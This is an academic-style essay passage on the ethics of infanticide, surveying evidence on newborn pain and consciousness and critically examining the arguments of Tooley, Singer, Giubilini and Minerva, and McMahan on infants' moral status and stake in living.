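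Both studies suggest that the systems for sensing pain and for finding it unpleasant are largely working in a baby born at full term. They differ on whether anyone can be conscious of pain without a well-connected prefrontal cortex. In the 1940s surgeons cut some of these connections in patients with severe chronic pain, and many of the patients said they still felt the pain but no longer minded it. So conscious pain probably doesn't require these connections, but minding it might. The evidence is weakest for very premature babies, whose connections for finding pain unpleasant are also immature.

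### Are newborns conscious at all?

Research on consciousness in general points the same way, with some dissent. Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in the cradle*, reviewed four kinds of evidence and concluded that consciousness is probably present in early infancy and perhaps before birth. One kind comes from playing babies many short sequences of sounds that all end on an odd note, then a sequence that doesn't, which is now the surprise. Passos-Ferreira (2026), in *Infant Consciousness*, reports that newborns' brains respond to such surprises much as conscious adults' brains do. Another kind comes from brain networks that support awareness in adults. Hu, Cusack and Naci (2022), in *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness*, found key features of these networks in babies at full term, although the networks were still far from fully developed.

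The studies of attention that Passos-Ferreira describes tested infants of three to five months, not newborns. *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness* (2024), a reply to the review, accepts its method of looking for clusters of signs but points out that other signs suggest consciousness starts later. For instance, some theorists think that conscious sight requires feedback between visual areas of the brain. Adults can fail to see a shape flashed just before another image because the second image disrupts this feedback. Infants under about six months do not show this effect, which suggests that their feedback is undeveloped, but it could also mean that they see something adults miss.

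Most specialists agree with the review. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) received 247 replies from people at two conferences. Three-quarters said that newborns are typically conscious, 9% said they are not, and the rest were undecided. When asked what kinds of experience newborns have, 87% included feelings such as pleasure and pain. Fewer than a quarter of the people invited replied, and expert opinion can be wrong, as it was about surgery. Even so, a full-term newborn probably feels pain, and a doctor doesn't need to be certain before giving a painkiller. Goksan and colleagues cite a review which found that babies in intensive care underwent an average of 11 painful procedures a day, and that 60% received no painkilling drugs.

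### Hassoun and Kriegel's argument

Philosophers have also used doubts about infant consciousness to defend infanticide. Hassoun and Kriegel (2008), in *Consciousness and the Moral Permissibility of Infanticide*, offer a conditional argument, which says what follows if a certain view of consciousness is right. Williamson, in *Infanticide and Potentiality*, sets it out in steps that come to this:

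1. It is wrong to kill a creature intentionally only if it is a person.
2. Only a creature that can have conscious mental states is a person.
3. A mental state is conscious only if the creature is aware of being in it.
4. A creature cannot be aware of being in a mental state without a concept of self.
5. It is reasonable to believe that infants lack a concept of self up to some age.
6. So it is reasonable to believe that killing some infants is permissible.

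The fifth step looks strong. In the 2026 survey, 49% of respondents thought self-consciousness develops after six months of age, and another 22% put it between birth and six months. The third and fourth steps are the problem, because together they imply that a baby without a concept of self has never consciously felt pain. If so, surgeons who operated on newborns without anaesthetic caused them no suffering. The brain evidence counts against this implication, and acting on it would be reckless. Only 22% of survey respondents thought theories of this type were promising.

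The argument also depends on what "concept of self" means. Passos-Ferreira reports that newborns can tell their own crying from another baby's, and may have a minimal sense of self. If a minimal sense is enough for conscious pain, newborns may well have that sense, and the fifth step fails. If conscious pain requires more, such as thinking of oneself as someone who has a past, the fourth step is hard to believe, because a man who had lost all sense of his past to amnesia could still have a toothache.

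Even if it is reasonable to believe that young infants are not conscious, it doesn't follow that anyone may act on that belief. A hunter who reasonably thinks that the shape behind a bush is a deer should not shoot if there is a one in ten chance that it is a child.

A newborn who was not yet conscious would become conscious later. Hassoun and Kriegel reply that it might still be permissible to kill oysters even if they would become self-conscious on a trip to Mars in a space elevator. But a baby needs only food, care and time to become conscious, rather than an extraordinary journey.

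Williamson objects that the same reasoning would excuse slavery. He considers a toddler who has a concept of self but does not yet want to be free. Nearly everyone would think it gravely wrong to alter the child's brain so that the desire never formed and then keep the child as a slave. Yet the child only ever had the potential to want freedom. Hassoun and Kriegel could answer that the toddler is already a person, and that slavery harms a person in other ways.

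### Painless killing

Sentience gives us a strong reason not to hurt newborns, but they can be killed painlessly. If a doctor gives a sleeping baby an injection that kills it before it can wake, the baby doesn't suffer, so its interest in not suffering gives the doctor no reason to refrain.

Rodger and colleagues argue that if a newborn is protected only against pain, surgeons would also be allowed to take its organs under anaesthetic, researchers to experiment on it, and parents who wanted a boy to have a daughter painlessly killed. They are criticising the view that only beings with more advanced minds have a right to life, but their objection is at least as serious for an account that gives infants only an interest in avoiding pain.

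A worse problem is that if avoiding pain were a baby's only interest, a painless death would serve it better than eighty happy years, because every life includes some pain. Almost nobody believes this, so the account has to count good experiences as well as bad ones. It also needs the premise that death is bad for a baby because the baby loses the good experiences it would have had.

Many people would accept this premise for any sentient being with a good life ahead. Suppose a newborn has a disease that will kill it painlessly tonight, and a cheap drug would cure it. It is hard to believe that the drug would do the baby no good, or that parents who refused it would deprive the child of nothing, but both follow if death does not harm the baby. The baby neither wants the drug nor knows about it, but its interests don't depend on that.

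Others think that a newborn has an interest only in how its life is going now. On their view, a being has a stake in its future only if it has some mental connection to it, perhaps a desire to go on living. The child who would enjoy the pleasures of childhood won't remember being a newborn, and if the newborn dies, that child will never exist to miss them. A couple who decide not to conceive don't deprive anyone of a happy childhood, and perhaps a newborn's death doesn't either.

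Defenders of this view can answer the objection that it would let a doctor implant in a newborn a capsule that will cause agony ten years later. They can say that the doctor wrongs the ten-year-old, who will exist and suffer, whereas if the doctor kills the newborn, there will never be a ten-year-old to wrong.

The drug is a harder case for them. They can say that parents should give it because it will lead to a happy life, but that makes saving the baby much like conceiving another one. The comparison leaves out the baby who already exists, whose brain will grow into the boy's. More plausibly, the drug benefits this baby, though the baby's stake in the future may be weaker than an adult's, as McMahan thinks.

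Even an interest in living does not amount to full moral status, because the interests of others can outweigh it. If only interests count, it is sometimes permissible for surgeons to kill one newborn and use its organs to save several children.

### Animals that feel as much

Many animals are at least as sentient as a newborn. In Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's survey, 92% of respondents said that some cats are conscious, and 75% said that newborns typically are. The questions differed, and the one about animals had no option for undecided respondents, so the gap may not mean much, but the answers give no support to the claim that babies feel more than cats.

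Animals may suffer more than newborns in some ways. For example, a dog that has had injections before may tremble on the vet's table, whereas a newborn probably cannot dread a needle. But newborns may feel light pricks more strongly than adults do.

Pain might also do babies lasting damage. *Synchronous brain activity in newborn infants and their mothers*, a plan for a study of pain relief, cites evidence that babies who undergo more painful procedures have differences in brain development and more problems with sensory processing later. Sicker babies need more procedures, so illness may explain part of this. If pain does cause the damage, that is an extra reason to spare babies pain, based on harm to their later lives rather than on the pain itself.

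Basing some moral status on sentience fits much of what people think about animals. Clarke and Savulescu observe that many people give some moral status to mammals, fewer to birds and fish, and fewer still to insects. In the survey, confidence that the animals are conscious followed a similar order, falling from 92% for cats to 74% for fish and 48% for flies.

The drawback is that sentience gives no reason to rank a baby above an animal that feels as much. Most people would accept part of this, since they would be appalled if a vet operated on a conscious dog, but the implications for killing are harder to accept. If an interest in living counts, a newborn usually has more good years to lose than a dog, but that difference lies in their futures, not their capacities to feel. If only suffering counts, a farmer may kill a healthy pig as long as he stuns it first, and sentience gives a healthy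 newborn no better protection.

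## Self-awareness and the desire to go on living

Most adults want more than to avoid pain. They want to finish a degree, meet their grandchildren or simply be alive next year, and killing them in their sleep defeats all of these wants. Perhaps that is why killing an adult is so much worse than killing a pig. Michael Tooley used this idea to defend infanticide in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972). He argued that a being with no conception of itself as lasting through time cannot want to go on living, and that a being which cannot want this has no right to life.

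Tooley knew that this conclusion would disgust people. He compared their disgust to how earlier generations had felt about masturbation, and suspected that philosophers who dismissed infanticide without argument were defending a taboo.

### Tooley's argument

Tooley used the word "person" for any being with a serious right to life, so when he denied that newborns are persons he was making a moral claim. His reasoning comes to this:

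1. A being has a right to something only if it is able to want that thing.
2. The right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
3. So a being has a right to life only if it is able to want to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
4. A being can want something only if it has the concepts needed to understand it.
5. So a being has a right to life only if it has the concept of a subject that continues through time, and believes that it is one.
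6. Newborn babies do not have this concept.
7. So newborn babies have no right to life.

Tooley based his first premise on how people give up their rights. If you own a watch, other people must normally leave it alone, but a friend who smashes it at your request does not violate your rights. Tooley concluded that other people's obligations depend on what the owner wants. On his analysis, you have a right to something if you are a conscious being who can want it and others are obliged not to deprive you of it when you do. This obligation is prima facie, meaning that a weightier consideration can override it.

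He supported the second premise with a thought experiment in which scientists reprogram a man's brain to give him someone else's memories, beliefs and personality. The man's body would go on living, but most people would say that the scientists had destroyed him. The right to life, then, protects the subject of experiences and not the organism.

The fourth premise depends on the view that wanting something requires some idea of it. When we say John wants an apple, we mean he wants it to be true that he is eating one, and he cannot want that without some idea of apples and of eating. Wanting a pain to stop requires much less understanding, which is why Tooley thought a kitten could have a right not to be tortured but no right to life.

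Tooley saw that the first premise was too simple. A man who is temporarily depressed may say he wishes he were dead, a woman in a deep sleep wants nothing at all, and someone who has been indoctrinated may be eager to be sacrificed to the gods. Anyone who kills them surely violates their right to life. Tooley therefore allowed that we can violate someone's right to a thing if they would want it now were it not for emotional disturbance, temporary unconsciousness or conditioning. He left the exact wording open. All three people already have the concept of a continuing self, so the exceptions do not extend to newborns.

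If the sleeper counts because she would want to live if she were awake, it seems the baby should count because it would want to live if it were older. Tooley answers that the sleeper has a concept of herself now, even though she isn't using it, whereas the baby has yet to acquire one. That is a real difference, but suppose an illness wipes out a man's concept of himself, and his doctors know that it will return within a year as his brain heals. Until then he can no more want to go on living than a newborn can, yet hardly anyone would think he had lost his right to life. Tooley could reply that the man keeps the right because he once had the concept, but then the right doesn't depend on having the concept now.

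### Whether rights depend on desires

Tooley's reason for the first premise supports a different rule at least as well. In the story of the watch, an owner can release other people from their obligations. So perhaps other people must not take away what someone has a right to unless that person has expressed a wish to lose it. This rule needs no special exception for the sleeping woman, since she has not asked anyone to kill her. A newborn cannot ask, because it has no concept of its own life or death, so under this rule nobody can be released from the duty not to kill it.

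This objection undermines Tooley's argument without showing that newborns have a right to life. An oyster cannot release anyone from a duty either, so this inability does not establish that a being has rights. The alternative rule covers how a right lapses but not which beings have rights.

Rights also seem to protect people from losses they cannot understand. A two-year-old has no concept of fertility, but a doctor who sterilised her for no medical reason would wrong her. Tooley considers a similar case, in which a young child inherits an estate. He is inclined to say that the child has no right to it yet but will acquire one as an adult, and that nobody else has a right to it in the meantime. He could likewise say that the doctor wrongs the woman the girl will become. It is more natural to say that the doctor wrongs the girl, because sterilisation damages an interest she already has. If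 rights protect interests, and a newborn has an interest in living, then a newborn could have a right to life.

Tooley himself moved in this direction. In a 1983 book, also called *Abortion and Infanticide*, he linked rights to a being's interests rather than to what it can want at the time. Rodger and colleagues quote his later statement that "a thing's interest is a function of its present and future desires". Tooley did not think this helped newborns, even though a baby who survives will one day want to be alive. In his view, no single person persists from infancy to adulthood, so the later desires belong to someone who does not exist yet.

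The revised argument therefore depends on a disputed claim about identity that the original did not. Most people who look at a photograph of a newborn and say "That's me" mean it literally. If they are right, the baby in the photograph had an interest in living, even by Tooley's revised standard.

### When children become aware of themselves

The sixth premise, that newborns have no concept of a continuing self, is the least controversial. Even if newborns have a minimal sense of self, thinking of oneself as someone with a past and a future requires much more. It is harder to say when children acquire that idea.

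Psychologists have usually tested for self-awareness with a mirror. A researcher secretly puts a spot of colour on a child's face and watches whether the child touches its own face when it sees its reflection. Rodger and colleagues cite research showing that children commonly start to pass between 18 and 24 months. But the results vary greatly between cultures. In one study of children aged 18 to 20 months, more than half of those in Germany, Greece and Costa Rica passed, compared with 4% in Cameroon. The test probably partly measures how children have learned to behave in front of mirrors or with adults, since Cameroonian toddlers are unlikely to know so much less about themselves.

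A child could also recognise herself in a mirror without any idea that she existed yesterday. In a more direct test of that idea, a researcher films a child while secretly putting a sticker in her hair, and shows her the film a few minutes later. Most four-year-olds reach up for the sticker, but most two- and three-year-olds do not, although many of them can name the child on the screen. At about four, children also begin to do reliably well on tests in which they must choose something they will need later. Rodger and colleagues cite the psychologist Philippe Rochat, who thinks that children do not see themselves as lasting through time until they are three or four.

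This is awkward for Tooley, whose requirement is much closer to what the sticker test measures than to what the mirror test does. If Rochat is right, then on Tooley's account killing a healthy two-year-old would not violate a right to life. Very few people who accept infanticide would accept that. Tooley might say that a child can have a simple version of the concept long before she can use it to interpret a film, and he expected that it would take subtle experiments to find the age at which children acquire it. A one-year-old who holds up her arms to be carried plainly expects something to happen to her next. But the simpler the concept, the more animals will have it. Chimpanzees often pass the mirror test. Tooley accepted this risk, and warned that if many animals turned out to have the concept, our ordinary treatment of them would amount to murdering innocent persons.

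### Singer and the replaceability argument

Peter Singer reached a similar view of newborns without relying on a theory of rights. For most of his career he was a preference utilitarian, who held that we should do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. On this view, killing an adult who wants to live thwarts a very strong preference, while a being that is conscious but not self-aware has no preferences about the future to thwart.

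If only preferences counted, painlessly killing a happy baby would not matter. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, calls this highly implausible, and explains that Singer avoids it by also counting the happiness that the death prevents. But Singer treats this as an impersonal loss, meaning that what matters is how much happiness there is, not who has it. Creating another being with an equally happy life can therefore make up for the death. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument.

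Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, traces the argument that creating a new animal can compensate for killing another to the Victorian writer Leslie Stephen, who joked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since farmers would stop breeding pigs if people stopped eating bacon. The argument needs what Singer calls the total view, on which we should maximize total happiness, even by creating new beings. On the rival prior existence view, we should consider only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we do, so a new pig cannot compensate for the loss of the old one.

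Singer accepts that if animals are replaceable, so are human beings at a similar mental level. He imagines parents ordering a clone of each newborn child for spare organs. Scientists alter the clones so that their minds never develop beyond an infant's. The clones live happily until surgeons painlessly kill them, and the money from the organs pays for the next batch. Singer finds it hard to see how anyone who uses the replaceability argument to defend eating meat could object to this without favouring human beings simply because they are human.

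Singer has also applied the argument to real babies. *The Dangerous Philosopher*, Specter's 1999 magazine profile, quotes a passage about a newborn with haemophilia. If the baby's death would lead the parents to have another child with better prospects, and would harm nobody else, the total view implies that it would be right to kill the baby. Singer thinks this is less bizarre than it sounds, because many couples already abort a fetus with a disability and then try again. In an interview quoted in BioEdge's *Peter Singer*, he asked, "why limit the killing to the womb?" Modern treatment now allows most people with haemophilia in rich countries to live nearly normal lives, so a doctor who had killed such a baby in 1979 would have relied on a forecast that turned out to be much too pessimistic.

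Singer's best support for replaceability is a pair of cases from Derek Parfit. A pregnant woman learns that her fetus has a defect that a harmless pill would cure, but she doesn't take it. Another woman learns that any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same defect, but she doesn't wait. Parfit and Singer think the women act equally wrongly. Yet the second woman's child cannot complain, because if her mother had waited, she would have had a different child. So it seems to matter how well off the people we create will be, as well as how we treat people who already exist.

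That conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't establish replaceability, because neither woman kills anyone. We can agree that a woman should wait to conceive a healthier child and still think that, once a child exists, its interest in living counts against replacing it with a healthier one. Singer also needs the claim that a newborn has no such interest.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that Singer's view could rule out killing even adults. If we should satisfy as many preferences as possible, it seemed we could kill an adult who wants to live, as long as we created someone else whose equally strong desire to live would be satisfied. Singer replied that satisfying a new preference does not make up for thwarting an old one, just as nobody makes himself thirsty because there is plenty of water. He suggested that creating a preference is like running up a debt, and that satisfying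 it only pays the debt off.

But everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied, so on this view every life has negative value overall and it would be better if nobody had children. To avoid that conclusion, Singer allows that things like happiness, love and knowledge also have value that does not depend on preferences. McMahan argues that this brings Hart's problem back. If the good things in a new life can outweigh its unsatisfied desires, then the good things in enough new lives can outweigh one adult's desire to go on living. But if they can never outweigh unsatisfied desires, it is wrong to have children.

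McMahan agrees with Singer that some animals and some human beings are replaceable and that persons are not, but thinks the reasons must be different from Singer's. His criticism matters for newborns because Singer uses the desire to live to explain why we may replace a baby but not an adult. If that desire does not make adults irreplaceable, something else must, and newborns might have it too.

### A period after birth

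Someone who accepts these arguments still has to decide how long after birth the law should permit infanticide. Tooley suggested that the period might be about a week, because the reasons for wanting infanticide would usually be apparent by then, and that psychologists could later help adjust it. According to an editorial on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, once proposed two days, so that doctors could check for abnormalities.

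Singer and the philosopher Helga Kuhse proposed 28 days in their book *Should the Baby Live?* (1985). Tham (2011), in *"After-birth abortion" aka infanticide*, quotes Singer's explanation that 28 days is clearly too early for an infant to have a sense of its own existence over time, and that it gives a couple time to decide not to continue a life that has started very badly.

*Infanticide in bioethics* (Baranová, 2025) describes other restrictions that Kuhse and Singer added. They held that killing a baby wrongs its parents if they want the child, and that killing a disabled baby is unjustified if someone else is willing to adopt it. They also wanted written consent from the parents and certificates from two experienced doctors, one of them a paediatrician. These rules would protect nearly every healthy baby in a rich country today, where couples wait to adopt, but would protect a healthy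 baby much less in a place where nobody had the means to take it in.

Singer later gave up the 28-day line. *Peter Singer Says Full Moral Status Not Earned by Babies*, a hostile article in First Things, transcribes his remarks at a Princeton conference in October 2010. He called the line "not a practical suggestion" and thought the law might have to treat birth as the boundary, perhaps with exceptions for severe disability. But when asked to set the law aside, he said that moral status develops gradually. He thought a baby might have some status after a few months, and "perhaps" full status "only after two years".

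This was a change of mind about legislation, and the theory behind it stayed much the same. A gradual view fits the evidence about children better than a sudden threshold, since no single test shows when a child becomes self-aware. But it also implies that killing a one-year-old is in itself less wrong than killing a five-year-old, which most parents with children of both ages would find unbelievable.

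### Giubilini and Minerva

In 2012, Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva extended the argument beyond disabled babies in *After-birth abortion*. They argued that neither fetuses nor newborns have the same moral status as actual persons, and that it does not matter morally that both are potential persons. They also argued that adoption is not always best for the actual people involved, since a mother may suffer more from knowing that her child is alive somewhere else than from its death. They concluded that infanticide is permissible in all cases where abortion is.

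Giubilini and Minerva chose the phrase "after-birth abortion" to stress that a newborn's status is like a fetus's rather than a child's. According to a reader's reply to their article in the Journal of Medical Ethics (2012), they avoided the word "euthanasia" because the baby's interests need not be the reason for the killing. The reason could be the burden on the parents, and BioEdge quotes a passage in which Giubilini and Minerva mention social, psychological and economic costs.

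In Practical Ethics' *Liberals Are Disgusting*, the journal's editor defended his decision to publish the article, whose authors had received death threats. He said it repeated arguments Tooley and Singer had made famous, and its new contribution was to apply them to the interests of mothers and families.

Regina Rini complains that Giubilini and Minerva run two arguments together. Apart from the comparison with fetuses, their case depends on defining a person as someone "capable of attributing to her own existence some (at least) basic value", so that losing it would be a loss to her. Rini points out that you can value your own existence in two ways. You can value it directly, by thinking of yourself as someone with a life and wanting that life to continue, or indirectly, by wanting something that you need to be alive to get.

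If a right to life requires valuing one's existence directly, then newborns, many adults with severe intellectual disabilities and almost all animals have no right to life. Giubilini and Minerva cannot consistently require this, because they say that many of these adults and animals are persons. If valuing one's existence indirectly is enough, newborns seem to qualify, since they want warmth, food and touch, and grasp, suck and cry to get them. Giubilini and Minerva assert that a newborn can hardly have aims, but Rini finds no argument for this that would not also exclude the animals they count as persons.

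This is a good objection to Giubilini and Minerva, who owe an account of what an aim is. It is less clear that having such aims would give a newborn a right to life. McMahan uses Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional desires, which matter only if you are going to be alive, and categorical desires, which give you a reason to stay alive. Wanting a drink of water is usually conditional, while wanting to see your daughter grow up is categorical. McMahan thinks the first desires we acquire are all conditional. If so, someone could painlessly kill a newborn that was fed, warm and asleep without frustrating any of its aims. Rini could answer that a baby who turns towards its mother's voice wants her company for its own sake, and not just to relieve some discomfort. But a puppy wants its mother's company too, so the newborn would be no better protected than the puppy.

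Rini also suggests that birth might make a moral difference to the baby itself. Before birth, the umbilical cord supplies what the fetus needs without any effort, but afterwards the baby has to breathe, digest and look for warmth, and so begins to have aims. But a premature baby on a ventilator, fed through a tube, does hardly more for itself than a fetus of the same age, and Rini would presumably not want the baby's right to life to depend on the ventilator.

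### Other wrongs to infants

Most of these philosophers accept that some infanticide is permissible, so their critics can no longer refute them just by pointing out that their theories permit it. Rodger and colleagues therefore look for conclusions that are harder to accept. They argue that if a newborn has no right to life, and only weak interests that the interests of persons can override, it could be permissible not only to use it for organs or experiments, or kill it for being a girl, but also to abuse it sexually or kill it because of the colour of its skin.

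Because a newborn has an interest in not suffering, nobody may hurt a baby for entertainment, and an experiment that caused severe pain would need an enormous benefit to justify it, if anything could. If the baby is going to survive, concern for the child it will become also rules out experiments that leave it brain-damaged and abuse that leaves lasting injuries, since these harm someone who will certainly have a right not to suffer such harm.

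Neither reason applies to a baby who feels no pain and does not survive, so these accounts still fail to forbid painless experiments, organ removal under anaesthetic or the killing of an unwanted daughter. Sexual abuse is the worst case for them, because an abuser who caused no pain and then killed the baby would escape both objections, even though the killing obviously makes what he did worse.

Some philosophers accept part of this. Rodger and colleagues quote McMahan admitting that his view would allow surgeons to take organs from orphaned newborns to save other children, a conclusion he accepted only with "considerable unease". Others appeal to the effects on society. Singer and Deane Wells opposed taking organs from infants because a society needs to maintain a caring and protective attitude towards its babies. Joel Feinberg held that newborns are not persons but that killing them would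 weaken a kindness that benefits everyone.

Rodger and colleagues reply that if this attitude is so important, it should also count against killing disabled newborns, which Singer permits. They add that these explanations are mistaken because abusing a baby is wrong because of what the abuser does to the baby, and would be just as wrong if nobody else ever found out.

Killing a daughter for being a girl is the weakest of their examples, because we can explain well why it is wrong without appealing to the baby's status. The killing treats girls as worth less than boys, and so insults every girl and woman. Many people who support abortion rights object to sex-selective abortion for this reason. But the explanation is incomplete, since most people think the chief victim is the daughter.

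Defenders of these accounts could instead say that newborns have some strong rights but no right to life. If babies have rights over their own bodies, as Robinson suggests, then the abuse, the experiments and the removal of organs would violate those rights. This is hard to reconcile with at least the 1972 version of Tooley's account, in which a being can have a right only to what it is able to want. A newborn has no more concept of control over its body than it has of its own future. If a baby can have a right over its body without understanding what that means, then Tooley's first premise is false, and a baby's lack of a concept of its own future does not show that it has no right to life.

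## Psychological continuity and the infant's stake in its future

Tooley's later defence of infanticide relied on the claim that no adult was ever a newborn. This claim follows from a popular theory that psychological continuity makes someone the same individual over time. Psychological continuity consists of the overlapping chains of memory, desire, intention and character that link you today with you last year.

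Philosophers use these chains to answer two questions. One is whether some past or future individual is you. The other is how much reason you have now to care about a future individual in the special way you care about yourself. McMahan discusses both at length in *The Ethics of Killing*. He thinks each of us was once a newborn, but that a newborn has only a small stake in the life ahead of it.

### Whether you were ever a newborn

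Derek Parfit gave the theory an exact form. His version counts the direct psychological links between a person on one day and the next, such as memories, lasting beliefs and intentions carried out. Parfit calls the connection strong if there are at least half as many links as hold over a day in the lives of nearly all adults. On this view, you are the same person as someone in the past if a chain of strongly connected days joins the two of you and never branches. So you can be the same person as the child who started school, even if you don't remember that day.

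Psychological continuity does not extend back through infancy. McMahan points out that a forty-year-old has many more links with herself at twenty than a two-day-old baby has with itself the day before, and Parfit concedes that an adult is not strongly connected to herself twenty years earlier. If the theory is right, each of us began to exist in early childhood and was never a newborn. In *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence*, a review of McMahan's book, DeGrazia (2003) calls this the Newborn Problem and finds the conclusion hard to believe.

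A defender of infanticide could welcome the conclusion that we were never newborns, because killing a newborn would then only stop one of us from coming into existence, as contraception does. But McMahan asks who was crying in the cot. If it was the human organism, then presumably the same organism later learned to think, and being a person is just a phase of its life. If it was some other conscious being, that being must have ceased to exist when the child became self-aware. McMahan thinks this second answer requires too many beings.

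A defender of the theory could say the question is only about words. If two friends play tennis every week and others join them until there is a club of twenty, it doesn't much matter whether we say the first two were already the club. McMahan replies that it is hard to think of ourselves this way. Someone with early Alzheimer's disease who asks whether she will still be there at the end is not asking how people use the word "person".

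If a woman learns that the last stage of her illness will be very painful, she will fear the pain as her own, even though no memory or plan will link her to the patient who suffers it. Bernard Williams described a similar case in which a mad scientist says he will erase all your memories, beliefs and desires and then torture your body. Most people would dread the torture as well as the erasure. McMahan concludes that you exist as long as your mind does, and that your mind exists as long as enough of the brain areas that produce your consciousness can still do so. He calls this the embodied mind account.

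On this account you began to exist when your brain first became capable of consciousness, which McMahan dates to between 22 and 30 weeks after conception. Killing a full-term baby therefore kills someone. McMahan describes a fetus before 22 weeks as "an unoccupied human organism", and his reasoning does not depend on whether the organism is in a womb or an incubator. A very premature baby's brain may not yet be able to support consciousness, in which case killing the baby would not kill anyone who had begun to exist.

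DeGrazia accepts that McMahan avoids the Newborn Problem but thinks his account has other problems. It implies that you are not an animal, only a part of one. It also seems to imply that two conscious beings are sitting in your chair, you and the animal you belong to. McMahan answers that when you honk a car's horn, the horn and the car both make a noise, but there is only one noise.

DeGrazia then asks what kind of thing a mind is. McMahan rejects souls, so a mind must be physical. It cannot be the brain, since a corpse has a brain. If it is a brain in working order, your brain and your working brain seem to be two different objects in one skull. DeGrazia prefers the philosopher Eric Olson's view that each of us is a living human organism and was once a mindless fetus. The main objection is that if surgeons moved your cerebrum into another body, you would expect to go with it, not to stay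 behind in a body that could breathe but not think.

This dispute matters for embryos and very premature babies, but both sides agree that you were once a full-term newborn. DeGrazia also largely accepts McMahan's account of why we should care about our own futures, and on that account the newborn's stake in its future is small.

### What ties a being to its future

Parfit imagines a woman whose brain hemispheres are transplanted into her two sisters. She cannot be both of the people who wake up, and neither has a better claim than the other to be her. Yet the operation does not seem as bad for her as dying. Parfit concluded that what matters is the relations that normally come with identity, rather than identity itself, and McMahan agrees. These relations can be stronger or weaker.

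McMahan tests this with an imaginary treatment he calls the Cure. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you painlessly within five years. The treatment would give you about sixty more years, which as a whole would be better than your entire life without it. But it would wipe out all your memories and radically change your character and values. McMahan expects most people to have doubts about the treatment and many to refuse it. He thinks this is because the sixty years would seem too much like somebody else's.

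According to McMahan, the strength of your ties to your future depends on how much of your mental life will last, how rich it is, and how much your earlier and later states refer to each other, as when you carry out a plan or remember a wedding. A dog keeps most of its beliefs and habits, but it has few of them. McMahan imagines a creature that feels constant pleasure but cannot remember anything from a few seconds ago. He thinks there would be only a weak reason to keep it alive for its own sake, however much pleasure lay ahead.

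A newborn's ties are also very weak. It has no desires or plans for its future, few of its traits will last, and as an adult it will remember nothing of this time. McMahan therefore discounts what it loses by dying. He multiplies the value of each future good by a fraction that represents the strength of the ties between the being now and the being that would enjoy the good. Counted in years, the calculation is:

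stake in living = the sum, over all future years, of (value of the year × strength of the ties to that year)

McMahan calls this stake a time-relative interest, because it changes as the being changes.

### A worked example

McMahan gives no figures and says there is no agreed method for measuring these interests. The numbers in the table are invented. One good human year counts as 1, and each victim has a single average figure for ties to the future, although a person's ties to next week are stronger than their ties to old age.

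| Victim | Years lost | Value of each year | Strength of ties | Stake in living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetus at 30 weeks | 80 | 1 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Newborn | 80 | 1 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Two-year-old | 78 | 1 | 0.4 | about 31 |
| Five-year-old | 75 | 1 | 0.6 | 45 |
| 20-year-old | 60 | 1 | 0.9 | 54 |
| 90-year-old | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Adult chimpanzee | 25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 |

The newborn loses 20 more years than the 20-year-old but has less than a sixth of the 20-year-old's stake. Without the discount for weak psychological ties, the newborn's death would be worse. The chimpanzee's stake is just below the newborn's, but this ranking depends on the figures. If the newborn's ties were 0.05, its stake would be 4, less than the chimpanzee's.

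On McMahan's account, death is bad for the newborn itself, not only for its parents or because the world will contain less happiness. It is usually worse for a newborn than for a fetus, because the baby's mind develops quickly after birth in response to new sights and sounds. But the change is gradual, so death a minute after birth is hardly worse than death a minute before. Death is much less bad for a newborn than for an older child, and McMahan thinks it is worst somewhere between childhood and early adulthood.

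He supports this ranking by comparing a newborn's death with a failure to conceive. When a couple don't conceive, the world may lose a happy life, but nobody loses it. An adult who dies loses years to which they had strong ties. A newborn's death seems to fall between these cases. If identity were all that mattered, the worst possible death would come just after a being began to exist, even though never existing would have been no loss to it.

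McMahan also thinks most people share his ranking. The science writer Robert Wright reports that parents grieve more for an adolescent than for a baby of three months. Wright explains this by evolution, since an adolescent is nearing the age to have children and has taken years of effort to raise. McMahan replies that we make the same judgement about other people's children, where the evolutionary explanation is weaker. But grief is a poor measure of what the child lost, because parents have known an adolescent for much longer. People also spend heavily on intensive care for premature babies, which is hard to explain if they think these deaths are minor losses to the babies.

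McMahan also compares a woman of 35 with the fetus she will deliver the next day. If the doctor does nothing, the fetus will die and the woman will live for another 35 years. A treatment would save the fetus but make the pregnancy fatal to her, and the child would die at about 35 from an incurable condition. Each would lose 35 years by dying now, and nearly everyone would save the woman. The discount explains this, but so does the belief that a doctor may not sacrifice a patient to save someone else.

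A similar case seems to count against the discount. A doctor can save a day-old baby, who will then die at 35 of the same incurable condition. With the invented figures, the baby's loss from dying now would be 35 × 0.1 = 3.5, and the man's loss from dying at 35 would be 45 × 0.9 = 40.5. Saving the baby therefore leads to the worse death, yet surely the doctor should do it. McMahan answers that the baby's present stake, however small, counts in favour of living, and that an early death would not have better served any interest it has later. Preventing someone from existing can sometimes spare them future pain, but it cannot protect their interest in staying alive.

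### What babies remember

McMahan's discount depends partly on the fact that adults remember nothing of their infancy. Babies might not store memories of particular events, or might store them and later lose access to them.

Tristan Yates and colleagues looked for the first signs of such memories in *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants* (*Science*, 2025). They scanned 26 babies aged 4 to 25 months while showing them pictures of faces, objects and scenes. They later showed some of these pictures next to new ones and treated longer looks at the old picture as a sign of memory. From about age one, babies looked longer at a picture if it had produced more activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that adults need for remembering events. Yates and colleagues conclude that babies of this age can store memories of particular experiences, and that we may forget our early years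 mainly because we cannot retrieve what we stored.

This hardly affects the discount for newborns, since the youngest babies in the study were four months old and the clearest results came from those over a year old. McMahan himself notes that newborns react differently to music they heard in the womb, so they do retain something, but recognising a tune is a weak connection to an adult life.

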